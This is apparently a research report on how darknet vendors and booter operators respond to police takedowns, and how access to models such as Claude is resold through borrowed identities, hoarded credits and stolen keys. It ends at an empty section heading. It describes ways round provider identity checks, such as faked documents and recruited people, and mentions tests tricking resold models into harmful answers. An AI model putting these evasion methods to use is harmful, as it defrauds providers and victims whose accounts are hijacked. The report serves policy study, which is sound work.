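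A later study seems to contradict this. In *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, Ladegaard (2019) identified 672 vendors who were active on Silk Road 2 shortly before it closed. Of these, 357 kept selling on Agora and 298 on Evolution. Some probably sold on both, so the two figures can't be added, but at least 53 percent kept selling on at least one of the two markets. They earned $27.9 million on Agora in just under ten months and $12 million on Evolution in about four and a half.

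Ladegaard suggests that the results differ because the two studies covered different markets, and because he collected data every day while the earlier data were patchy. The studies' different definitions probably explain more of the gap. The 6 to 8 percent covers only dealers who had no shop on a surviving market. Ladegaard's count appears to include every Silk Road 2 dealer who sold elsewhere afterwards, even those who had opened a second shop before the raid. If so, dealers with a second shop carried on, while those without one mostly disappeared, at least under their old names.

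Nobody knows how many of the missing dealers stopped selling. They could have taken a new name, gone to a smaller market, returned to selling face to face, or waited more than twelve weeks before selling again. Ladegaard probably missed people for similar reasons. He found 84 vendors from the original Silk Road still earning money on Silk Road 2 nearly a year after the FBI's raid, about 15 percent of the vendors there, and considers this a conservative count.

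Losing many sellers may not reduce trade much, because most sell very little. Soska and Christin found that about 70 percent of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1 percent made 51.5 percent of all sales. If every seller in the bottom group quit after a raid, buyers might barely notice. *Multi-homing sellers and loyal buyers on darknet markets*, a master's thesis (Calis, 2018), found that sellers who had also traded on a market that closed went on to sell significantly more on a surviving one, presumably because their customers followed them.

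The finding that light users quit when a market closes, while heavy users move to another, is therefore fairly secure for trade but less so for individuals. Someone who already has a fallback loses little from a closure. The same is likely true of someone who misuses AI and already has accounts with several providers when one of them asks for a passport.

### How vendors take their reputations with them

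A vendor who moves to a new market starts with no reviews, and buyers have good reason to distrust a familiar name, since anyone can register it. Signing keys solve much of this problem. The vendor writes a message naming the old and new shops and signs it with the secret key. Buyers who have the public key from the old shop can check the signature, even if police have seized the old market's servers.

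The signature proves only that whoever wrote the message has the secret key. The vendor may still be dishonest, or police may have seized the key along with the vendor's computer. But the signature lets a vendor take their reputation to another market, which weakens one of the main reasons to stay on one market or to quit when it closes.

Markets competing for established vendors have reason to accept this kind of proof. Some waive the bond, a deposit that new vendors must otherwise pay. One vendor told Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues that a place on one top market was enough to get the bond waived almost everywhere else (*The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, 2022).

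#### Flugsvamp's sellers choose a new home

Flugsvamp was a Swedish market that specialised in domestic deliveries, which spare vendors the risk of sending drugs across a border. Operation Onymous disrupted it in 2014, but it came back as Flugsvamp 2.0 and later 3.0. Between 2015 and 2021 the estimated value of its trade grew nearly sixfold, and it had around 150 vendors at its peak.

The administrators of Flugsvamp 3.0 shut it down on 30 October 2021, citing unspecified security reasons and denying an exit scam. Flugsvamp 4.0 opened three days later. Despite the familiar name, vendors avoided it amid rumours of fraud, and most moved to Archetyp, a German-run market. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* (Waldner and Moeller, 2024) traced 83 Swedish vendors who went there.

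Waldner and Moeller argue that a busy vendor loses more money by waiting, while a small one can wait to see what others do. They found a moderately strong correlation between vendors' daily sales and their order of arrival, and forum posts suggested that smaller vendors followed the well-known ones. But the sales figures come from Archetyp, so early arrivals may have sold more partly because they came early. The sample also includes only vendors who reached Archetyp, so it can't be used to estimate how many of Flugsvamp's sellers gave up.

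The Swedish case shows that a market's brand matters less than its vendors' reputations. The administrators had a new site running within days, but the sellers went elsewhere.

#### Archetyp closes in turn

Archetyp grew by taking in vendors from markets that had closed. Sarah Fares, writing about its closure for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, says it encouraged them to post signed migration messages so that customers could recognise them. By June 2025 it had about 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users. Riehle (2025) reports in *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* that they had traded drugs worth at least €250 million in just over five years.

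That month police from several European countries seized its servers and €7.8 million in assets, and arrested eight people, including the man they believe ran it. Fares writes that within hours vendors were on forums, offering proof of their identities and telling buyers where to find them. Many went first to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. The main meeting place was Dread, a forum on the Tor network that no single market controls.

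The move was disorderly. Within 48 hours swindlers had opened a fake "Archetyp V2", and others posed as well-known vendors to offer false refunds. The new arrivals overwhelmed Abacus, causing outages, and users began to suspect that its operators were about to leave. Deposits slowed sharply, according to Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site. On 28 June somebody withdrew more than $320,000 from the wallet that Abacus used for day-to-day payments. The market disappeared soon afterwards, and Dread's administrator thought an exit scam was the most likely explanation.

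Something similar had happened ten years earlier. After Operation Onymous, Evolution's share of reviews on the markets that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed rose to about 72 percent, and by March 2015 its operators had stolen the escrow money. A sudden influx of users from closed markets leaves more money in the operators' hands, which probably makes theft more tempting. Some of the damage from a police closure may therefore come weeks later, when the operators of another market steal its users' money and shut it down.

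### Stolen data and identity papers

Nearly all this evidence comes from the drug trade. Goods that don't have to be shipped may move between markets more easily. Soska and Christin found that digital goods made up an unusually large share of sales during upheavals, most clearly in October 2013 after Silk Road closed. They suggest that such goods let vendors fill a new shop with listings quickly.

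Ouellet and colleagues studied the trade most similar to that in AI accounts. Between November 2020 and February 2021 they tracked 979 vendor names on 17 markets that sold stolen bank accounts and credit cards, fake passports and driving licences, and services for stealing data. Partway through, on 11 January 2021, police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest darknet markets.

The study counted a link from one market to another whenever a vendor on the first began selling on the second, even if the vendor also stayed on the first. Of the 272 possible links, 95 existed in the month before the seizure and 122 in the month after. The seizure seems to have spread vendors across more markets, which would make the next seizure less disruptive for them.

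Vendors tended to take routes that other vendors had taken in the previous month. The researchers expected this tendency to strengthen after the seizure, when people might look to their peers for reassurance, but it did not. The inflow of vendors also became slightly less concentrated on a few markets. This differs from the rush to a single market in the Bitcoin data, though the measure here counts routes rather than people or money.

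The evidence is limited because the study covers only one seizure and the month on either side of it. The study had no comparison group, and DarkMarket's listings were incomplete for the three weeks before it closed. Another big market had shut the previous August, so some of the movement may have begun earlier. The study also measures where vendors advertised rather than what they sold. The researchers asked 360 vendors for interviews and got one full and one partial reply. One vendor said they weren't worried about closures because they had "plenty of backup storefronts already active".

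This suggests that closing a market would be a weak measure by itself against the sale of AI accounts. A vendor with a list of stolen keys can post it on several sites in an afternoon. The keys may be more vulnerable than the market, since a provider can cancel them wherever they are on sale, which police cannot do with drugs.

### Did any closure lower the total for long?

Total trade recovered within months of most closures. It took under four months after Silk Road closed, and sales recovered about two months after Operation Onymous. In July 2017, police took down two large markets, AlphaBay and Hansa. The number of open markets on a list that Ladegaard tracked fell from 26 to 17, and was still 17 eleven months later. But fewer markets can handle the same trade, and ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total volume kept growing in those years and declined only from the end of 2018.

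A closure may have had an effect even if trade later returned to its old level. The markets were growing quickly before Onymous, so two months of falling sales and sign-ups may have left them smaller in the spring of 2015 than they would otherwise have been. These studies cannot measure the difference, because there is no comparable darknet without police action to use as a control.

The best candidate for a lasting fall in trade is the one that followed the closure of Hydra, a Russian-language market whose servers German police seized in April 2022. Hydra had been taking most of the world's darknet market revenue. Chainalysis estimated that revenue across all darknet markets fell from about $3.1 billion in 2021 to about $1.5 billion in 2022. Several Russian-language successors divided up Hydra's customers, but Chainalysis's estimate for 2024 was still only around $2 billion.

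Part of that decline may not be real, because some markets now take Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, recipient and amount, and estimates based on Bitcoin's ledger leave out those payments. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed also disrupted payments in 2022. Still, a fall of about half in a year, with only a partial recovery two years later, is much larger and longer than any decline that followed the closures of Western markets.

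When Hydra closed, its users had no market of comparable size to move to. After Silk Road 2 closed, by contrast, vendors could turn to Agora and Evolution, which were already large and worked in the same language and the same way. Hydra had also built its own system of local couriers, who hid drugs for buyers to collect, and its successors had to rebuild much of it.

Archetyp's closure probably made little difference to the world total, whether or not its vendors kept selling. Its sales averaged less than €50 million a year, a few percent of Chainalysis's figure for 2024. Vendors quickly reappeared on forums, which is good evidence that they meant to carry on, but it is hard to infer from this how much they went on to sell, especially as one of the two main places they moved to collapsed within weeks.

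The contrast between Hydra and the Western markets suggests that the effect of an identity check at one AI provider would depend heavily on whether misusers can get a similar model elsewhere without one. If they can, the Western markets are the better guide, and the check would probably deter casual misusers and send determined ones to another provider. If every provider of a model with no close substitute required a check, the effect would be more like that of Hydra's closure.

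## When has enforcement made sellers quit?

Arrests, police stings and website seizures have all made some sellers quit. Most of those who left seem to have had little to lose, and the trade as a whole usually recovered within weeks or months.

"Takedown" often refers to any of three different measures. Police can close a site, which leaves most of its sellers free and their reputations intact. They can arrest sellers, which removes a few people and may frighten the rest. Or they can destroy trust in a site, for instance by secretly running it and then revealing that they did. Many operations combine these measures, so it is hard to tell which one worked.

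### An arrest on Silk Road 2

In May 2014 US law enforcement arrested the leader of a drug-making operation who sold on Silk Road 2 under the name Xanax King. A team of nine ran the account and made about sixty sales a week, or 0.3 percent of the site's total. Investigators took over the account and kept delivering to its customers, which led to the arrest of nearly sixty more people. The news came out on 2 June.

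This case is unusually useful because Silk Road 2 stayed open for another five months. Sellers who were not worried could keep selling there, so researchers did not have to track them across other markets.

Chan and colleagues compared Silk Road 2 with its two largest rivals, Agora and Evolution, from April to October 2014, using buyers' reviews as a stand-in for sales. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another that the event should not have affected. Suppose weekly sales on Silk Road 2 fell from 100 to 60 after the arrest. If sales on the other markets stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be a 40 percent fall. If they grew from 100 to 150, the estimate would be a 60 percent fall, because Silk Road 2 would presumably have grown to 150 without the arrest.

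The comparison group was sellers on Agora and Evolution based outside the United States, who were less likely to worry about an American arrest. Relative to that group, American sellers' transactions on Silk Road 2 fell by 76.6 percent. The number of American sellers making sales in a given week fell by 58.9 percent, and average sales per seller fell by 36.2 percent. The shortfall was about 14,500 transactions a week, far more than the sixty the arrested team had been making, and the shortfall was still growing after twenty weeks.

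Transactions by sellers outside the United States fell almost as much, by 69.4 percent. Chan and colleagues suggest that the FBI's international connections made these sellers feel at risk too.

The effect was at least four times as large for sellers with below-median sales as for those above the median, and the same was true for sellers with below-median time on the site. Small sellers give up little income by stopping, and new sellers have little reputation to lose. In the 2024 version of the study, Chan and colleagues also found that sellers of dangerous drugs were more likely than others to be deterred.

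#### Did they stop, or move unseen?

Chan and colleagues found no sign that sellers had moved to Agora or Evolution. The number of sellers joining those markets each week did not rise after the arrest, and few newcomers had a name that also appeared on Silk Road 2.

However, these tests would miss sellers who took an unrelated name, went to a smaller market, or already had a second shop. The study removed sellers from the comparison group if they had the same name on Silk Road 2, and its migration tests counted only newcomers. A seller with shops on both Silk Road 2 and Agora could therefore have moved all their business to Agora and still appeared to have quit. Such sellers were probably common, as Ladegaard found that more than half of Silk Road 2's last vendors kept selling on Agora or Evolution after it closed.

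The reviews also come from buyers, and investigators had just arrested dozens of people after posing as a seller. If frightened buyers stopped ordering, the data would look much the same as if sellers had stopped selling. Small and new sellers would probably lose their customers first, so even the difference between large and small sellers doesn't show whether the arrests deterred sellers or buyers.

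The measured gap of 76.6 percent may partly reflect growth on rival markets, so it does not mean that Silk Road 2 lost three-quarters of its trade. According to an FBI estimate cited in the study, the site was still selling at least $8 million worth of goods a month in September 2014 and had about 150,000 active users.

Still, this is better evidence of deterrence than a before-and-after count. The markets had followed similar trends before the arrest. When Chan and colleagues picked "treated" sellers at random and repeated the analysis 10,000 times, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The main limits are that they studied one arrest on one site, and that their data end after about twenty weeks because police closed Silk Road 2 in November.

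*From Darknets to Light*, a study of two markets that the police left alone, found that their vendors each made more sales after that closure, at lower prices. The closure therefore seems to have sent business to competitors, whereas an arrest on the same site seems to have shrunk the trade.

### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 American and Dutch police tried to prevent this kind of recovery by controlling the market to which people would flee.

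The Dutch police had received a tip about where Hansa, a mid-sized market, kept its server. After a year-long investigation, officers arrested its administrators in Germany and made a working copy of the site from servers in Lithuania. From late June the Dutch police ran Hansa themselves. They turned off encryption for private messages, which let them read buyers' postal addresses.

In early July the FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest market, and had its alleged administrator arrested in Thailand. It made no announcement, so users did not know why the site had vanished. Many moved to Hansa, where weekly sales more than doubled. On 20 July the police closed Hansa and revealed that they had been running it for 27 days. The Next Web's *Study* (2017) reported that the police had collected about 10,000 postal addresses and tens of thousands of messages.

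#### The sellers who reached Dream Market

Dream Market was the biggest surviving market. It had been gaining about 20 users a day before July, but then gained more than 60 a day, and on some days 180. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) used Grams, a search engine that connected darknet sellers' accounts by name or signing key, to look up all 220 vendors who joined Dream Market between 1 July and 1 September. Half had come from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The search found no history for the remaining 40 percent.

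Of the 131 vendors with a traceable past, 66 percent had kept both their name and their key, 20 percent had changed only the key, 8 percent had changed only the name, and 6 percent had changed both.

A vendor who changes only the name can still use the old key to claim their past reviews. One who keeps the name but changes the key looks much like an impostor. A vendor who changes both, and leaves no other trace, starts again without reviews or regular customers. Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare this to a restaurant with a Michelin star moving to another city under a new name and phone number. They did not measure how many sales the vendors lost.

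Many of the AlphaBay sellers arrived on Dream Market before the police revealed the sting on 20 July, when they had no special reason to hide. After that date, the number of vendors without a history rose, while arrivals from Hansa nearly stopped. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an August 2017 factsheet by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, reports that no new vendors registered on 22 and 23 July. This pattern fits sellers giving up the reputations that help them survive an ordinary closure, because the police might have linked those reputations to them and could use them as evidence.

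It is less clear how many sellers did this. Van Wegberg told The Next Web that the team strongly suspected the blank-slate vendors were old ones starting over, but couldn't prove it. Some may have been beginners, and the study doesn't report how many beginners joined in an ordinary two months. Hansa had also been a fairly small market, so few sellers might have arrived from it anyway.

The share of sellers who took precautions is also uncertain. In the factsheet, which covered the first 195 arrivals, 46 percent of traceable vendors had changed their name, key or both. In the final study, 34 percent had. The number of such vendors also fell, even though the final sample covered the same weeks plus two more, so the researchers probably reclassified some of them.

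Neither version can show how many sellers quit altogether. US officials said AlphaBay had 40,000 vendors, and fewer than 130 of them were among the newcomers to Dream Market. The study didn't follow the rest, some of whom already had shops on Dream Market, went to other markets or had long been inactive.

#### What happened to total sales

Estimates based on buyers' reviews suggest that total sales fell when AlphaBay closed and returned to their earlier level within about a month. The timing is approximate because buyers often leave reviews days or weeks after a purchase.

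In the last week of July, the security firm Cyberint checked the surviving markets for the BBC. According to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*, Cyberint found that listings on some had risen by nearly 30 percent, though sales appeared to be lower. Listings are a poor measure of trade because a seller can post the same goods on several sites.

Operation Bayonet seems to have harmed individual sellers more than the trade as a whole, because when a seller started again from nothing, other sellers could serve their customers.

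Police later seized another drug site, Monopoly Market, in secret. It went offline in December 2021, but Europol did not acknowledge the seizure until April 2023, which gave police nearly 16 months to study the data. Deposits to Western darknet markets then fell by a third, according to *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. TRM Labs wrote that it was too early to judge the operation's effects, and a brief fall in deposits is weak evidence that sellers had quit.

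### Sellers of denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

Booters resemble sellers of AI access more closely than drug dealers do. They don't have to mail anything, their customers need little skill, and some resell a larger booter's capacity through an API. Attacks are also easier to count than drug sales, because researchers run decoy servers that record many of them.

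#### Arrests, sentences and seizures, 2016 to 2018

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled weekly attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and a rising trend. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level and matched them with events in the news. Looking for events after finding the drops makes chance matches more likely than choosing the events first.

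The longest fall in attacks followed the October 2016 closure of the HackForums section where booters advertised and users compared them. The forum's owner closed it after a call from an FBI agent. Attacks were 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks. But in December, partway through that period, police in several countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booters' customers, so the closure may not explain the whole fall.

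In April 2018 police seized Webstresser, then the biggest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators. Attacks fell by 21 percent, but the drop began two weeks later and lasted only three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The FBI acted more broadly in December 2018, seizing 15 web addresses and arresting three operators. Attacks fell by 32 percent for ten weeks. Two of the three major booters closed, leaving the third with about 60 percent of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used separate traffic data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction, with one booter quickly resuming business at a new address.

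Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell by 40 percent for eight weeks around the October 2018 sentencing of one of the creators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. The fall was larger than after any of the seizures, but Collier and colleagues give it little weight because other events may have disrupted the market at the time and the effect varied greatly between countries. Attacks did not fall significantly when a British court sentenced the operator of another booter to two years in April 2017.

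#### Warnings to customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search adverts warning people who looked for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the adverts ran. Attacks on American targets, which Collier and colleagues used for comparison, grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to rise again a few months after the adverts ended.

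The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think it kept new customers from starting, since many people believed that using a booter was more or less legal. The campaign did not target sellers, and later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. An advert like this would probably do less to deter people who already know they are breaking the law.

#### The global seizures of 2022 and 2023

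On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them they had been dealing with the police. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the aim was to make customers worry that the next site might also belong to the police.

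*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the 48 booters after the seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose the targets. Of the 48, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 did not. Two of the operators who did not return gave up openly, offering their code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest went quiet. One operator wrote the day after the seizures that the income was too risky and that more police action was coming.

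Booters that returned got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, even though most had kept nearly the same name. Yet attacks fell by only 20 to 40 percent, and for no more than about six weeks. The two largest booters survived, and they made over half of the attacks that booters reported on their own sites. Small new booters made up for much of what the seized ones had lost. Vu and colleagues recognised returning booters mainly by their announcements to customers, so some of the new ones may have belonged to operators who seemed to have quit.

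Even the six-week fall may overstate the effect of the seizures. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of which had already come back after the December seizures. All 11 returned, typically in under two days, and attacks did not fall significantly.

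The table gives the estimates of Collier and colleagues for 2016 to 2018 and of Vu and colleagues for the later seizures.

| Date | Action | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | Sentence for a man linked to vDOS, a booter | −24% | 3 weeks |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | Search adverts in Britain | Growth stops in Britain | While the adverts ran, and shortly after |
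| April 2018 | Seizure of Webstresser, with arrests | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018 | Mirai sentence | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | Seizure of 15 addresses, three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | Seizure of 48 booters, seven arrests, fake sites | −20% to −40% | Up to about 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Seizure of 11 booters | No significant change | None |

Booters' customers rarely hid where they were connecting from. Vu and colleagues recorded 2.7 million visits to the seized sites and the fake ones. Only 2.3 percent came through a known proxy or similar service, and none came through Tor. About a quarter of visitors went to more than one of the sites, which means many already knew where else to look.

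### Personal risk, reputation and repetition

Fear of arrest is the best-supported reason for sellers quitting, but it seems to work only when the danger feels close. Sellers on Silk Road 2 had reason to think they might be next, because investigators had taken over another seller's account on the same site. Booter owners had less reason to think so when a distant operator was sentenced to prison. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a website seizure needs arrests to have a lasting effect, because the broad seizure of December 2018 came with arrests.

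Reputation gives established sellers a reason to stay in business that beginners lack, which helps explain why beginners left Silk Road 2 first. One of the few ways to put pressure on established sellers is therefore to make their reputation useless or dangerous to keep. Operation Bayonet did this, but many of the sellers it affected may have started again instead of quitting.

The evidence that repeated seizures make sellers quit is the weakest. Among the nine booters seized twice, the median time between registering a new address and being back online was one hour, so the operators may have learned to recover faster. American police seized one of NightmareStresser's addresses in 2022, but the service was still advertising itself as the "longest-running" of its kind in 2026. The US Justice Department seized it again that September but would not say whether anyone had been arrested, as Greig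 (2026) reported in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures drive out the less committed operators and that it may take many more rounds to remove the rest. They also found that users had become more afraid of arrest on HackForums, where people had once doubted that the British police had the skill to catch anyone. However, the number of posts was small, and the police had been posting there themselves.

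For someone selling AI access, losing an account is more like losing a web address than being arrested. Some booter operators kept spare addresses ready in case of seizure, and a seller can likewise keep spare accounts. Identity checks would add personal risk only if the name on the account led investigators to the seller.

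## How is AI access already resold under other people's identities?

Unauthorised resellers already sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini through accounts in other people's names, often at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. They get this access through accounts opened in false or borrowed names, free credits, shared subscriptions and stolen keys. An identity check makes false accounts harder to open but does little to stop resellers using stolen keys.

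Many resellers advertise on ordinary websites and apps, so customers don't need Tor to find them.

### Suppliers, resellers and customers

Chinese developers call a reseller of AI access a transfer station. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain in which almost nobody handles more than one or two steps. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other businesses supply them with foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The transfer station connects a pool of these accounts to a server outside China. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and send their requests to the server, which forwards them to Anthropic through one of the accounts. The customers include individual programmers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to the public on Taobao, a shopping site.

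This division of labour makes the chain easy to repair. If Anthropic closes one reseller's accounts, the merchants still have stock and the customers still want Claude. According to Qian, a replacement can be running within hours. The software is also easy to get. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers, 11 of which ran on freely available open-source programs.

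Resellers typically charge 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian gives three explanations for the discount. The reseller gets its access cheaply, may deliver a cheaper model than advertised, and may sell records of what its customers typed.

Qian relies on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. These are good evidence of how the trade works and what resellers charge, but Qian does not estimate how many people use it. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and Qian suggests that not all of that use was by Singaporeans. This is weak evidence of the trade's size, because Singapore also has many programmers for its population.

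### Accounts in false or borrowed names

To register with Anthropic from China, a customer needs a foreign phone number, a foreign card and a matching billing address. Account merchants obtain these in bulk. A photo ID and a live selfie are harder to supply. Qian reports that some suppliers use AI to fake documents and faces, while others send agents to lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America to recruit real people to complete the identity check. These recruits have genuine IDs that match their faces, but they may never use Claude.

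Qian does not say how often either approach gets past Anthropic's check. The article's best-documented precedent is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identified people by their irises. Merchants collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya for resale. This shows that people will sell a biometric check, but not that they can do so at the scale a large reseller needs, especially if a provider lets each person verify only one account, as OpenAI does for its API.

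Recruited people also bear risks that the reseller does not. Someone could later use their faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, and anyone investigating misuse would find their names first.

### Free credits and shared subscriptions

Some resellers exploit differences in what AI companies charge customers. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy at the API's per-token prices. A reseller can divide one plan among several people. Resellers also buy other users' spare allowances, use corporate and educational discounts, and collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives to new API accounts.

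Cloud companies give out larger sums in credits. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a service called Poison Claude, which sold Anthropic's models cheaply by hoarding $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business. A configuration error by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users, a modest number but one of the few direct counts of a reseller's customers. Another service attributed its low prices to start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic, but the service's own advertising is the only evidence that it used them.

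Kirk, who works for Okta, a company that sells login software, also reports on a fake sign-up campaign against an AI video company that offered free trials. In one month, Okta logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, or over 400 per address. Kirk does not report how many succeeded.

Much of this activity requires no criminal contacts, because people share the software openly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that turn free use of an AI product into an API. They found 513 projects drawing on 64 AI services, and 93 percent dated from 2026. One project turned the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a tool for writing code. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

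Not all of these projects are resellers, and some may serve only the person who installed them. The ten most popular had 89 percent of the projects' GitHub stars. The study suggests that regional bans are not the only reason for the trade. About half the projects drew on at least one of DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and ChatGPT, and DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese services that people in China can use without a middleman.

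Know-your-customer rules would affect the people who supply resold access unevenly. A limit of one account per person would badly hurt those who hoard sign-up credits, because they need many accounts. But someone who rents out spare capacity on their own subscription can pass any identity check. The provider would then have that person's name, and they might be able to tell investigators who bought the access.

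### Stolen keys and sessions

LLMjacking is using or selling AI access at a victim's expense. The thief may steal an API key, a cloud account or a session token, which is data that keeps a browser logged in. A stolen session token can let the thief into an account without a password or a second login step.

Okta examined how common such material is in criminals' hands. Malicious programs called infostealers copy login data from infected computers, and sellers give some of this data away to attract subscribers. One free batch, posted on the messaging app Telegram on 2 August 2026, came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched it for login data from AI services and counted how much had not yet expired.

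The batch contained 561 different session tokens for Anthropic, from 404 machines, or about 7 percent of the total. On the day of release, 164 of the tokens had not expired. Okta also found 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

Okta's broader conclusion, that most of the machines contained AI-related tokens, is weaker than it sounds because it depends on counting Google logins, which turned up on 4,144 machines. A Google login opens Gemini, but it also opens email and Google's other services, and many of those users probably had no paid AI plan worth stealing. Okta also checked the session tokens' expiry dates rather than trying the tokens, and some may have stopped working before those dates. But this was a small free sample, and paying subscribers presumably get fresher data.

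#### What the victims paid

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated at companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off access (quoted in Muncaster, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, 2026).

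*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while running up almost $1 million in charges for a single victim. A business paying its own bills would need about 16,700 monthly payments at that price to cover the charges. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

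Several victims had never used the AI services on their bills. Attackers had got into their cloud accounts and switched the services on. The cloud company may have known exactly who its customer was, but that would not have helped it identify the attackers.

Google also found that groups had begun to specialise. Some break in, while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen access, meter its use and sell it to subscribers. In one investigation, two groups appeared to be working together this way, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. This resembles the Chinese chain, except that thieves supply the access instead of account merchants.

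Companies tend to call in Mandiant after serious incidents, so these bills are probably much larger than average. Okta also mentions smaller losses, such as a software architect's $25,000 bill, as well as $600,000 in credits that an AI testing organisation lost through one stolen key.

Spending caps and alerts are a more direct defence than identity checks. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many providers set no limit on an account's use and bill periodically, so a victim may notice nothing until the bill arrives. Okta says some providers now detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards.

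Stricter checks on new accounts could make theft more attractive, because a stolen account that has already passed the check is worth more when false accounts become expensive.

### Do customers get the model they pay for?

A reseller can advertise one model and deliver a cheaper one, a practice known as model substitution. Customers see only the answers, so they may not notice.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the German information security research centre CISPA, searched the code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences for programs that requested an official model by name from an unofficial address. They then searched GitHub for other programs using the same addresses. They found 17 resellers, which had supplied model access for 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers.

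The best-known result concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37 percent through the three resellers. The resellers probably hadn't swapped in another model, because all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had saved money by reducing the "thinking" that the model does before it answers. Qian cites the result as evidence of model swapping and mistakenly attributes it to an audit of all 17 resellers.

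The evidence of substitution is stronger for other models. The fingerprint did not match the advertised model in 11 of the 24 combinations of reseller and model. For example, one reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like a small version of Qwen and did much worse than the real model on competition mathematics. But two resellers' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and still scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on the same mathematics test. A model that small could hardly score so well, so either the fingerprint was mistaken or the resellers were mixing models.

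Later studies report lower or less certain figures. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both by comparing their answers with those from the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheap services behaved differently from the real model, as did two of the ten that charged full price or more. With so few services, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of service and model had switched between suspicious and normal.

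Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that one of them charged the customer for the extra tokens. Their sample left out sellers that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English website, and it may include some authorised gateways, so it probably makes the trade look more honest than it is.

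BazaarLink's industry brief, *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market*, reports less substitution, with signs of it at 10 of 171 reseller addresses over two weeks and persistent signs at only 2 of 149. The studies used different tests and samples, so nobody can say what share of resellers cheat.

Poor quality might give some protection against misuse, because a criminal who pays for a leading model may get a weak one, but this protection is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues tried to trick the models into answering harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was less compliant through the resellers than through Google, while some other models were slightly more compliant.

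### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

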